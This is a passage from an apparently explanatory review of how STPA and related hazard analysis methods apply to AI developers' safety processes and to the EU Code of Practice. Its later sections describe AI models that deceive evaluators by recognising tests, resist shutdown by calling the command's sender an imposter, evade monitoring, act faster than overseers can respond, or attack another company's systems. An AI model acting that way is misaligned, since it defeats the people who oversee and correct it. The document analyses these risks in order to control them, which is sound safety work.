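*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a broader evaluation sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The participants were about 20 experts from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. More than 80 per cent had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA in workshops and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analysed by standard methods. They found out only afterwards which safety problems had emerged in service.

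This design protects against hindsight better than most because the people applying STPA did not know the answers. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the experts found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, but they don't say how many flaws the experts found or missed, or how many of their warnings were groundless. The quantitative results are survey answers. At least two-thirds of those who answered each question agreed on it, and everyone thought STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about automation and human factors. Most also believed that it would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current methods, although some had missed part of the discussion about that aircraft.

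Thomas, the first author, wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors. The experts took part because they were available, and the agencies were not asked for official positions. The report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The FAA reissued it in May 2025 with only an administrative code added, so the reissue is not new evidence.

The report's most persuasive case, in an appendix of earlier uses, is an STPA that Rolls-Royce engineers published in 2014. They analysed an airliner's engine control system that had already been through the standard reviews and two years of flight tests. They found a catastrophic scenario with a single common cause, as well as 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the design had to change. Other aircraft had control systems with the same purpose, which regulators had approved without an STPA. On two later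 occasions, one of these systems wrongly shut down both engines. Thomas and Van Houdt write that both events happened exactly as the STPA had predicted, and that the changes made after the second matched the requirements the STPA had produced years earlier.

The prediction was published before the event, so hindsight can't explain it. Still, this is one case, the systems that shut down were similar but not identical to the analysed one, and the account rests largely on a presentation by Thomas. Thomas and Van Houdt don't say how many of the 30 other causes have since led to trouble. If none have, the analysts still found the cause that mattered, but engineers would have had to deal with many others to benefit from it.

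### Both methods on an AI system

The closest thing to a direct test for AI is *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), a study of image generators. The team carried out both an FMEA and an STPA on each of three stages, from the training data to artists' use of the product. Rismani led all six analyses and spent about as long on each FMEA as on each STPA. The team used the same information for both methods and adapted neither to social harms.

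STPA and FMEA both uncovered social and ethical risks. Although FMEA is often called a component method, an analyst can also apply it to the steps of a process, such as choosing and labelling images, and so find problems that occur when no equipment breaks. But the analyst has to choose the steps, and a problem between two teams is easier to overlook if neither team's steps include passing on the information.

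Rismani and colleagues asked what each method could reveal, and they describe their analysis as illustrative and incomplete. The study does not show which method finds more, because one person used both and what she noticed with one could help her with the other. None of the researchers had developed STPA, although Rismani and her co-author Moon later based the PHASE guideline on it.

Across these studies, STPA's lead is larger when the people testing it are closer to the method. Its developers report that it found everything the older methods had found and more, the Stuttgart group reports a moderate lead, and Sulaman and colleagues report something close to a tie. This pattern does not prove bias, because the studies also differ in their systems, analysts and ways of counting, and experts may simply use STPA better than beginners do. The Stuttgart and car studies are the better guide to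 what an organisation's own staff would gain, because the people using STPA in them had a few hours of training or a few years of research experience.

### What a probability is good for

Suppose the invented developer's directors accept at most a 0.01 chance per release that a version exceeds its safeguards. The repaired fault tree gives 0.1 for the current process, ten times their limit. An STPA alone would show them that the board can approve a dangerous version, but not whether this is likely enough to justify stopping releases while staff fix the process.

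Probabilities also help a company decide which problem to fix first. Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA has no step for ranking hazards. In FMEA, the analyst ranks them by rating severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplying the three ratings. In the car study, the highest score was 80 out of 125. The attacker who impersonates a sensor scored only 15, despite the highest severity rating, because the analyst considered the attack very unlikely.

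These scores look more precise than they are, and Sulaman and colleagues admit that they can mislead. On their likelihood scale, a score of 1 means a 0.01 per cent chance and a score of 5 means a 50 per cent chance, so the chance grows 5,000 times while the score grows only five times. A fault tree does not distort likelihood in this way, though its numbers still need a source.

The invented developer might estimate its evaluation's miss rate by testing it on 20 models that staff had trained to have a dangerous capability. One miss would give the 0.05 in the tree. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for one miss in 20 runs from about 0.001 to 0.25. At the upper end, the original tree would have given 0.025 instead of 0.005. This fivefold error is serious, but the missing event caused a larger error that more testing would not have revealed.

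One participant in the FAA evaluation considered it misleading to give human performance a number, because that ignores the context in which people act. Others questioned using failure rates for a new technology, which has no history from which to calculate them before it enters service. An AI developer has a milder form of this problem. It can count how often past versions crossed a threshold, but the count helps only if the next round of training resembles the previous ones.

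Researchers have nevertheless begun to build quantified risk models for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors estimate bands of likelihood and severity and document their evidence and assumptions. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which contains nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimate how much an AI with a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. A computer then combines the estimates in many simulated runs.

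Such models could estimate how much harm to expect once a dangerous version is in use, which the developer's tree leaves out. But like the tree, they cover only the events someone has put into them. A model of what attackers do would not include a stale evaluation result unless someone added the developer's release process.

### Using the methods together

An AI developer can sensibly start with STPA, drawing its control structure while the details are still changing, and then build fault trees for the parts that have settled. Wang and Wagner argue that fault trees and FMEA are hard to use in agile development because they need a detailed and stable design, whereas analysts can start STPA without one and use it to guide the design.

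Suppose the developer has adopted R-1, which requires the board to have a finished evaluation of a version before approving it. The analysts take the scenarios for UCA-2, the approval of a version that exceeds its safeguards, and estimate how likely each one is when a version crosses the threshold. The figures are again illustrative.

| Route to public use | Where it comes from in the STPA | Chance, if a version crosses the threshold |
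|---|---|---|
| The evaluation misses the capability | Unsafe feedback | 0.05 |
| The board approves despite a correct report | Unsafe controller behaviour | 0.02 |
| The version goes out without approval | Unsafe control path or process | 0.01 |
| A manager overrides R-1, and the result is for an earlier version | Unsafe feedback, as on day 7 | Depends on the number of overrides |

If nobody overrides R-1 and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 0.078. Multiplying by the 0.1 chance of a crossing gives about 0.008 per release, just within the directors' limit of 0.01. If managers override R-1 at one release in ten, the result rises to 0.017, which exceeds the limit. To stay within it, managers could override R-1 at no more than about one release in 43.

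The STPA had already suggested counting overrides as an early sign of rising risk, and the fault tree shows how many are too many. Neither method alone would have given the developer both. This allowance is probably too high, because managers are likely to ask for an override when a release seems especially valuable, and the versions with the biggest improvements are also the most likely to cross the threshold. The routes are therefore not independent, and the true risk is higher.

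Some scenarios will have no credible probability, such as the chief executive shortening the release calendar next year. Leaving one of these out of the tree in effect assigns it a probability of zero. The analysts should therefore give the directors a list of the unquantified scenarios along with the 0.008 figure, so that nobody mistakes that figure for the total risk.

FMEA is still useful where equipment or software can fail in well-understood ways, as with servers that might keep offering a version after the operations team withdraws it. The FMEA in the car study identified eight hazards that the STPA did not, which is a reason to use both methods when the stakes are high. A participant in the FAA evaluation thought STPA could complement existing methods on large airliners and might suit smaller, lower-risk aircraft even better. Thomas and Van Houdt say that more work is needed to define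 how far an STPA can satisfy existing aviation rules.

A probability also lets the developer test its analysis against experience. At 0.008 per release, a year of 52 releases should produce about 0.4 versions that exceed their safeguards. Suppose staff test the year's versions again with longer evaluations and find three that did. If the tree were complete and its numbers right, this would happen in fewer than one year in 100. The analysts should then check the estimates and return to the control structure to look for a route they left out.

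## How far STPA reaches emergent, organisational and social risks of AI

The main argument for using STPA on AI is that it covers risks beyond component failures, including those that people call emergent, organisational or social. It covers some of these much better than others, partly because people use "emergent" to mean several things.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

In discussions of AI, an emergent risk can come from interactions between parts, from abilities that nobody designed but a model acquires in training, or from effects on society as many systems spread.

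In STAMP, emergent properties arise from interactions between a system's parts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls a property emergent if it is simple to describe for a whole system but hard to describe for its parts. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) The day-7 release fits this definition. "The board always sees a result that is two versions old" is a simple description of the company, but nobody could arrive at it by describing the evaluation, the board or the filters alone. STPA addresses such risks directly because a control structure maps interactions.

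An analyst works through that map one control action at a time, which makes it easier to miss many small changes that happen together. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two other methods to a generic AI developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. One of these, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result. Using FRAM, they identified a pattern of drift in which, over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each choice is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so the safeguards weaken together.

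The scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues highlight from their STPA concern delays, not drift. But every FRAM pattern led to a hazard already on their STPA list, so STPA had identified the hazard but not the drift as a route to it. They worked from public documents and could not confirm that the drift happens in any real company.

STPA offers less for abilities that appear in training. Suppose the invented developer tests each version for help with poisons, and a new version turns out to be good at breaking into computers. The four steps would not have predicted this. The analysis can only treat it as a mistaken belief that the version could do less than it can. Barrett and colleagues list this among the flaws in a controller's process model, and say it can happen because new abilities emerged or because the model deliberately underperformed in its tests. They also list the opposite mistake,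 in which people overestimate a model and rely on it for work it cannot do.

Treating the ability as a mistaken belief is still useful. H-1 covers any ability that exceeds the safeguards, including one nobody has thought of, and SC-2 requires the developer to notice and respond. But somebody has to discover the ability by testing the model or watching people use it. Kroll and colleagues argue that unexpected behaviour in a poorly understood system is a kind of surprise and doesn't prove that the system has gained new capabilities. The release board faces the same problem whether an ability is new or merely unnoticed, because the safeguards don't cover it.

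Whether STPA can deal with effects on society depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Suppose 20 cities use the same program to assess welfare claims, each handles 1,000 claims a year, and the program wrongly refuses one claim in 500. Each city sees about two wrong refusals a year and may treat them as unrelated. A ministry that collected complaints from every city would see about 40 and could order a correction, but suppose no ministry does this. An analyst would have reason to look for this missing feedback only if the boundary included the ministry as well as the cities.

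Other effects have no obvious controller. If people gradually come to depend on AI for their decisions, no single company or ministry can reverse that by command. Barrett and colleagues leave such cases outside their analysis. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) counts regulators and elected officials among the controllers that keep a system safe. Dietterich considers this level of control poorly developed for general-purpose AI, and lists competition between nations as part of the problem. An analyst could draw such a control structure and show that a controller is missing, but no single reader could supply one.

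Slow harms also fit awkwardly into STPA's definition of a hazard as a state to avoid. If caseworkers check the program's advice a little less each year, the analyst has to decide at what level of checking the hazard begins. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call for new hazard analysis techniques that cover both acute and chronic risks. They also warn that as AI becomes embedded in its social surroundings, the system boundary turns out to be wider than people anticipated.

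### Dobbe's case for system safety

The argument for considering these wider boundaries in AI owes much to Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. Its main claim is that design choices in the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people who use it, the people it affects and the institutions around it.

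One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts where crime will happen. Researchers have proposed ways to measure and reduce bias in the predictions. But if police already make more arrests in certain neighbourhoods, they may continue to do so with a corrected model, and those arrests become training data for the next one. Dobbe recommends drawing the system boundary to include the places the data come from and the police work that uses the predictions. An analyst would then have to consider discrimination by the police as well as bias in the model.

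Dobbe also lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of how the process behaves. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A program that rated people's risk of fraud contributed to the scandal. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. The authorities could act, but by his account they relied on illegitimate information, had no safeguards, and had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family. He argues that if the process model had included the families' finances and health, a constraint against unjustified accusations would have followed.

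This diagnosis identifies what was missing but not why nobody had supplied it. Two of Dobbe's other lessons are relevant to that question. Organisations tend to move towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and people stop reporting problems if they expect blame. In a short summary of the chapter, Dobbe gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Leveson speculated that competition with Airbus had contributed to the two crashes, and the US House of Representatives later reached the same conclusion. It also found wrong assumptions about the technology and the pilots, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest, and too much influence by Boeing over its overseers.

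An analyst can express each of these findings in STAMP's terms. Competition is an influence on the managers who set priorities, concealment is missing feedback to the regulator, and Boeing's influence is an arrow pointing the wrong way in the control structure. But analysts may still not write these causes down.

### Will a company record its own incentives?

The House of Representatives investigated Boeing from the outside, after the crashes. An STPA normally takes place before an accident, and the company being analysed usually pays for it. Kroll and colleagues describe several pressures that preceded past disasters, and an honest analysis of the invented developer would need to include similar ones.

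| Pressure | Case in Kroll and colleagues | Possible entry for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Boeing told regulators that a system's record in a military tanker was enough evidence, although the 737 MAX version differed | The directors tie managers' bonuses to release dates |
| Constant rush | The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and the submarine was later lost | The chief executive sets a calendar that is shorter than the evaluations allow |
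| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed a danger, and the bank changed the test's assumptions | The evaluation team softens a report because managers rejected the last one |
| Passing on responsibility | After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver | Managers expect the operations team to catch whatever the evaluations miss |

The bank is the most instructive case. Its risk department correctly found that its bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, then changed the core assumptions of the risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

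A company could change an STPA in the same way. Suppose an analyst writes that the chief executive sets a short calendar because the directors judge her by the number of releases, and a manager changes the reason to "scheduling constraints". Both versions would pass a check against the standard because they have the right format and trace to the same hazard, but the edited one no longer shows the directors what they could change.

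There is little published evidence on how often companies remove such entries. Google's published analysis of its staff training programme recommended stronger support from its leaders, so internal review does not always remove organisational causes. But that programme involved much less money and public attention than the release of a new model.

Appointing an official critic may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which someone assigned to argue against a group had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was not genuine. A few engineers sincerely and repeatedly warned of the danger before the *Challenger* launch, but they had no power to stop it.

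Kroll and colleagues see more promise in commitments that leaders make in advance. Many internet companies set an "error budget", which is the amount of downtime a service may have over a period. Once the service uses it up, new features have to wait. Leaders can usually override this rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The invented developer could treat R-1 the same way. The fault tree allowed about one override in 43 releases, or roughly one a year, and the directors could set this limit before anyone had a valuable release to defend.

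According to Kroll and colleagues, error budgets work because a reputation for reliability serves the company's long-term interest. They argue that where safety conflicts with both the company's short-term and long-term interests, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, for example from a regulator.

Outsiders can also find organisational gaps without the company's cooperation. Carlucci and colleagues combined the published safety documents of AI developers into a description of one typical company and looked for control actions without a named controller. They found four such actions: keeping the access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting use of the model, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could widen the model's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that these controllers are missing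 in practice, since companies may not have published who they are. Motives are harder to find this way, because companies rarely publish them.

A reviewer can get some of the same information without asking anyone to admit to a motive. Dietterich treats budget cuts and staff reductions as disturbances that a safety controller must withstand. The reviewer can ask, for each loop in the developer's control structure, what would happen if the team lost half its staff. If the evaluation team would then need 20 days instead of 10, the reviewer has found a route to the hazard, whatever the reason for the cut.

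### Who decides what counts as a loss

STPA starts from losses that stakeholders will not accept, but it has no rule for settling disagreements about which losses to include. The choice of losses can determine what the analysis finds. Suppose the Dutch authorities had carried out an STPA with a single loss, money paid to people who commit fraud. Refusing an honest family could never lead to that loss, so the analyst would have left that cell in the table of unsafe control actions empty. The analysis of the invented developer has the same gap, because suspending a harmless customer doesn't lead to L-1, though the customer might consider it a loss.

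Dobbe recognises this problem. He writes that system safety methods "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and he wants vulnerable people to have a say in designing the controls. His later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts contributed. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, but doesn't discuss how complete its lists are or how the experts chose them. Its glossary also defines a system as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, which leaves out the people who use them.

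Someone has to choose what goes on any list, and an STPA is open to the same criticism if the analysts don't report who chose the losses. Its advantage is that analysts choose the losses in a separate step and write them down, so other people can see what was left out and object.

Carlucci and colleagues show how a reasonable choice of boundary can affect this list. They give the developer six losses, including stolen intellectual property and loss of control over its own code. They assign deaths and humanity's loss of control to society, a stakeholder one level up. They keep the two levels apart so that the analysis stays precise enough to produce requirements, and they note links to wider risks where relevant. For example, stolen intellectual property may create a liability for society, such as the uncontrolled spread of the technology. But a company that used only its own losses could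 rank a danger to the public by how much it would harm the company.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that governments, companies and civil society may be unable to agree on common constraints because their values differ. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can always meet a few plausible conditions of fairness.

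The theorem is less of an obstacle to listing losses, because a list can include everyone's losses without ranking them. The difficulty returns when two constraints conflict. For example, a filter that blocks questions about poisons may stop a murderer, but it may also stop a doctor treating a poisoned patient. Listing both losses makes the analyst examine both cases, but somebody still has to decide how strict the filter should be.

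Involving the people affected can improve the list, but somebody must also choose who takes part. For the welfare program, de Troya and colleagues invited ombudsmen and civil society organisations, partly for the sensible reason that people who suffer harm often need legal or technical help to make their case. But the researchers chose the groups, and no welfare applicant took part.

Companies may consult people too late to influence the analysis. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the US AI industry that found companies mostly gathered commercially relevant concerns, usually began late in development, and rarely included people who were affected by a product but did not use it. STPA starts with a list of losses, and the rest of the analysis depends on it, so people first consulted during testing are too late to help decide what it includes.

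Wikipedia is a better example. Its community could report problems with a machine-learning service called ORES, test early models, adjust their settings and relabel the training data, and this resolved many errors. According to Kroll and colleagues, this worked only because the people running ORES had organised the whole project around such contributions.

### When nobody can read the controller's rules

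Some critics doubt that STPA suits systems that learn. An analyst can read an ordinary program's rule for choosing actions, but can't read a large model's rule in the same way. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to reinforcement learning (training by reward), says that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained network.

STPA already copes with human controllers, whose inner workings are opaque. Barrett and colleagues point out that people and AI models are both "grown" rather than built, and that the inner workings of both are hard to see. An analyst can study a pilot's decisions without examining the pilot's brain. But analysts can interview pilots, and they know a good deal about how people behave when tired or hurried. They have much less experience of how a new model behaves in untested conditions.

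In a 2025 brief, Dobbe goes further, calling "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and recommending simpler models, or no AI, for many safety-critical uses. He sees large generative models as the extreme case of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility", the tendency of software to grow more complex than its makers can understand because no physical material limits it. Dietterich's point about purpose supports part of Dobbe's argument. Except in narrow applications, general-purpose AI has no defined operating domain, meaning the conditions for which engineers design a system and check its safety.

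Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in dependable systems, consider aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They recommend treating each model as an untrusted black box and having other software check its outputs. This fits STPA well, because an analyst can add the check to the control structure as a new controller. Such checks work best when the purpose is clear, as with the calendar agent whose emails a program could check for private information.

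The approach is weaker for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it's hard to specify a correct answer for open-ended tasks, and that the checker will probably need AI itself. They also note that a system's capabilities can cause harm even when nothing in it fails. Their two-page position paper argues for these views without testing them. The invented developer's filters should differ from the model they check, or both may miss the same things.

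### When the model has aims of its own

An AI with its own goals could deliberately defeat the controls. Barrett and colleagues describe a model that behaves well during evaluation because it recognises the test, then pursues other goals once it is unlikely to be caught. They classify this as a flaw in the controller's process model, because the staff wrongly believe they have verified the AI's goals.

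That classification is correct but understates the difficulty. The sensor on a locked aircraft wheel gives a misleading reading because of how it works, and does so the same way each time. A model that acts to avoid detection could answer accurately whenever it predicts a check. If staff repaired one feedback channel, it could mislead them through another. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that rejects a genuine shutdown command by claiming that its sender is an imposter.

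STPA has an advantage over FRAM when an AI agent might try to avoid monitoring. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent adapting its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. STPA assumes the worst case, and its analysts already ask how an adversary could cause each scenario, so they can also ask this with the model as the adversary. This will show which commands depend on the model's cooperation, but analysts can't be sure they have thought of everything a capable adversary would.

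Barrett and colleagues also describe an AI that refuses a command because it realises that obeying would create a hazard, much as a pilot may disregard an unsafe instruction. This refusal would look the same to the controller as a dangerous one. A developer that wants to be able to stop its model in every case therefore has to accept that it will sometimes do so when the model was right to refuse.

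Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, especially where it distracts from how components interact in real systems. Their concern about distraction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving the model's own behaviour out of an analysis. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in the same month the paper appeared, involved a real system with real supervisors.

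### When the model outpaces its controllers

People may also be too slow to control an AI. Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds, a monitor takes 10 minutes to flag a problem, and the person in charge takes 5 minutes to decide. The agent takes 450 actions before the stop command arrives. STPA is well suited to finding this problem because it includes a check for commands that come too late. In their analysis of the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues found that a stop command could arrive only after the agent had done harm, because of a slow decision procedure or a delayed signal.

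The delay was much longer in the Hugging Face attack, which began nine days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

The analysis also suggests that if nobody can stop the agent in time, the constraint has to apply before it acts, for example by requiring approval for anything that people cannot undo. Barrett and colleagues mention that controllers could also try to predict what the AI will do, but they expect people to do this poorly when the system is complex and fast. Approval in advance can also fail, because a reviewer who receives hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

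Controllers may fail to act even when they have enough time. Barrett and colleagues describe people who know they should shut down an AI but depend on it for revenue or essential services, or have staked their reputations on it. Failing to shut it down is an unsafe control action of the "not given" type, and a faster monitor would not prevent it.

### Showing that a system can't be controlled

Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach applies to systems that match or exceed people in general ability. They respond to the worry that nobody could control such a system by saying that drawing its control structure might show designers that they should not build it.

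This reply is stronger than it may look, because it takes less proof to show that a design is unsafe than to show that it is safe. Analysts need to find only one route to an unacceptable loss that no available control can block. Showing safety would require them to rule out every such route, and Barrett and colleagues accept that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee this.

But analysts would have to judge the abilities of a system that doesn't exist yet, and STPA can't predict which abilities will appear in training. Somebody with the power to cancel the project would also have to accept the result, which brings back the problem of incentives. Barrett and colleagues offer the reply only as a possible benefit of their framework, not as its purpose.

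Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the question is urgent. In October 2025, they considered artificial general intelligence remote and wanted attention on harms from people working with systems only slightly more capable than those of the time. STPA can neither support nor refute that forecast. They also argue, regardless of the date, that if a threat is existential, even a low probability calls for an enormous amount of assurance, and that tests and protections built into the model provide very little. They expect any real response to a takeover by AI to come from outside the system, and give the example of "coordinated destructive resistance". In STPA's terms, the controllers would then be governments and the public, and a developer that drew the system boundary around itself would leave both out of its analysis.

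## Using STPA in safety frameworks and under the EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, companies that develop the most capable AI models already have a public controller above them. The EU's AI Act obliges them to assess and limit "systemic risks", which are specific to these models and can spread on a large scale. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to give companies one way of meeting the Act's duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers systemic risk. The chapter's chairs assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying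 rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

### What the Code requires

The chapter's full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains separate duties on scenarios, modelling and estimation.

| Measure | What signatories must do | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, risk scenarios | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified | How many scenarios are appropriate, and in how much detail |
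| 3.3, risk modelling | Use "at least state-of-the-art" modelling methods, build on the scenarios, and take into account the information they have gathered | Which method to use |
| 3.4, risk estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm, using "at least state-of-the-art" methods | Whether to express the estimate as a number, a place in a matrix or a word such as "moderate" |

The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise. STPA fits this definition, but the chapter does not mention STPA, fault trees or FMEA. The only causal analysis method it names is "root cause analysis", which companies must include in serious incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) finds that the AI Act itself, California's law SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at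 the 2024 Seoul summit also leave risk modelling methods largely undefined.

The Code's root cause analysis covers the factors that contributed to the model's output and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. This is broader than the term "root cause" suggests, though Leveson would still object to the term. A CAST could supply this analysis and also explain why the company's staff acted as they did. Companies would have some time to do one, because the first report, due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, does not have to include the root cause analysis. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

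Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the invented developer's model is capable enough for the chapter to apply, a version that explains how to make a poison could fall under the first risk, which includes making such attacks much easier for malicious people. The developer's only loss, L-1, covers any death or injury, so it includes single poisonings that may be too small to count as systemic. But it leaves out manipulation that injures nobody, such as distorting an election. To cover all four risks, the developer would have to add losses and repeat the later steps for them.

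### What counts as state of the art

The Code defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". By these definitions, STPA could be state of the art even if no AI developer used it. But its long use in aviation would not be enough, because the research, governance, and technology have to be relevant to AI.

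Signatories accept that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced process. If they rely on a particular state-of-the-art method to show that they follow the Code, they must keep a written justification for choosing it. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, can ask to see the justification.

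Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling or on which kind of model suits which risk. A developer that chose STPA therefore could not assume that the AI Office would accept it, but no other method is the recognised standard either. The developer could best justify its choice by recording the dangers in its own systems that STPA found and its previous method had missed. The pilot that Mylius proposes would produce such a record.

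### Where each output fits

Most of what an STPA produces corresponds to something the Code already requires.

| STPA output | Duty under the Code | In the developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss scenarios | Risk scenarios and the pathways that risk modelling must specify | The board approves version 2 because of a result for version 0 |
| Unsafe control actions | Reasons for safeguards and for monitoring after release | UCA-15, an account left open to a user seeking help to hurt people, is a reason to flag conversations |
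| Constraints and requirements | Conditions for deciding whether to proceed with a release | R-1, no approval without a finished evaluation of the same version |
| Control structure | Clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk | The board may also be responsible for release dates |
| Assumptions | The foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for a release would no longer hold | No version scores more than 15 points above the previous one |

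The Code presumes that a company has allocated responsibilities properly if it meets several conditions. One is that the executive who monitors risk management does not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. An organisation chart may show this conflict of roles for an executive, but a control structure can also show it for a committee such as the release board.

The Code also requires a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable to complete a new assessment before making the change available. The invented developer released version 2 before the evaluation of that version had finished, and the version's true score of 60 was above the limit of 50. But the rule applies only when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its reasons no longer hold, and managers could argue that they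 had no such grounds because the board's latest result was 30. The loss scenario shows why this argument fails, since that result came from a different version.

Longer evaluations would increase the delay. Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is appropriate for most evaluations. If each evaluation took 28 days and the developer still released each version on the day it froze it, the board's latest result would be four versions old instead of two. The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is no more capable than one the developer has already assessed, but versions that each gain 15 points would not qualify.

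When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after its assessment. The board's alternative rule of approving a release only when the latest result is below 20 is such a margin.

### Where the probability and severity come from

STPA cannot supply the estimate that Measure 3.4 requires. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm, and lists STPA, fault trees and FMEA as techniques for building scenarios. In its example, an automated checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, a human's decision to override the checker is delayed, and a malicious user learns how to make a new pathogen.

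For the second part, they suggest asking experts when data are scarce. The experts need training to judge probabilities well, and a varied panel helps average out individual biases. Analysts can represent each uncertain quantity as a range of values, simulate thousands of cases, and revise the estimates as evaluations and incidents provide evidence.

Even the fault tree for the invented developer does not meet the Code's requirement, because it estimates the probability of the hazard H-1 and the requirement concerns harm. The tree put the chance that a version would exceed its safeguards at about 0.008 per release, or 0.4 a year. If one such version in 100 led to a serious poisoning (an illustrative figure), the developer should expect 0.004 poisonings a year, or one in 250 years. A real figure in place of the 1 in 100 would have to come from a study of attackers, and the severity of a poisoning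 from another estimate.

Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that could fill this gap. Analysts choose representative combinations of attacker, target and means of attack, and use historical data to set a baseline without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI model with a given test score would change each figure, as in SaferAI's models of cyberattacks.

One practical problem in joining such a model to an STPA is that the two fields use "hazard" differently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as "the source of risk", so the ability to explain poisons would itself be a hazard. In STPA, the hazard is a state the developer can avoid, in which a version with that ability is in public use behind weaker safeguards. Unless the team agrees on one meaning, it may count the same danger twice or leave a gap between the two models.

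Feedback loops cause another problem. Jackson and colleagues consider Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, a promising tool for setting risk thresholds. But a standard network can't contain loops, and a control structure consists of them. The analyst can get round this by giving each week its own set of events, so that the board's decision in one week depends on a test that began two weeks earlier, though the network then grows quickly. Even ten quantities form 45 pairs that might be related. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat the quantities as independent.

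### Thresholds, evaluations and emergency procedures

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and the protective measures the developer will take when a model reaches one. Mylius argues that an STPA can use information from the parts of a framework, and that its results can inform those parts.

An STPA can show where a company needs a capability threshold, because some control actions are unsafe only when a model has a particular capability. In UCA-2, for example, approving a release is dangerous only if the version's capabilities exceed its safeguards. An analyst can also use an existing threshold as the context for an unsafe control action, but doing this uncritically is circular. If the developer copies the limit of 50 from its framework into the analysis, the analysis can show whether staff respect the limit but not whether the limit is right, which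 staff would have to test separately.

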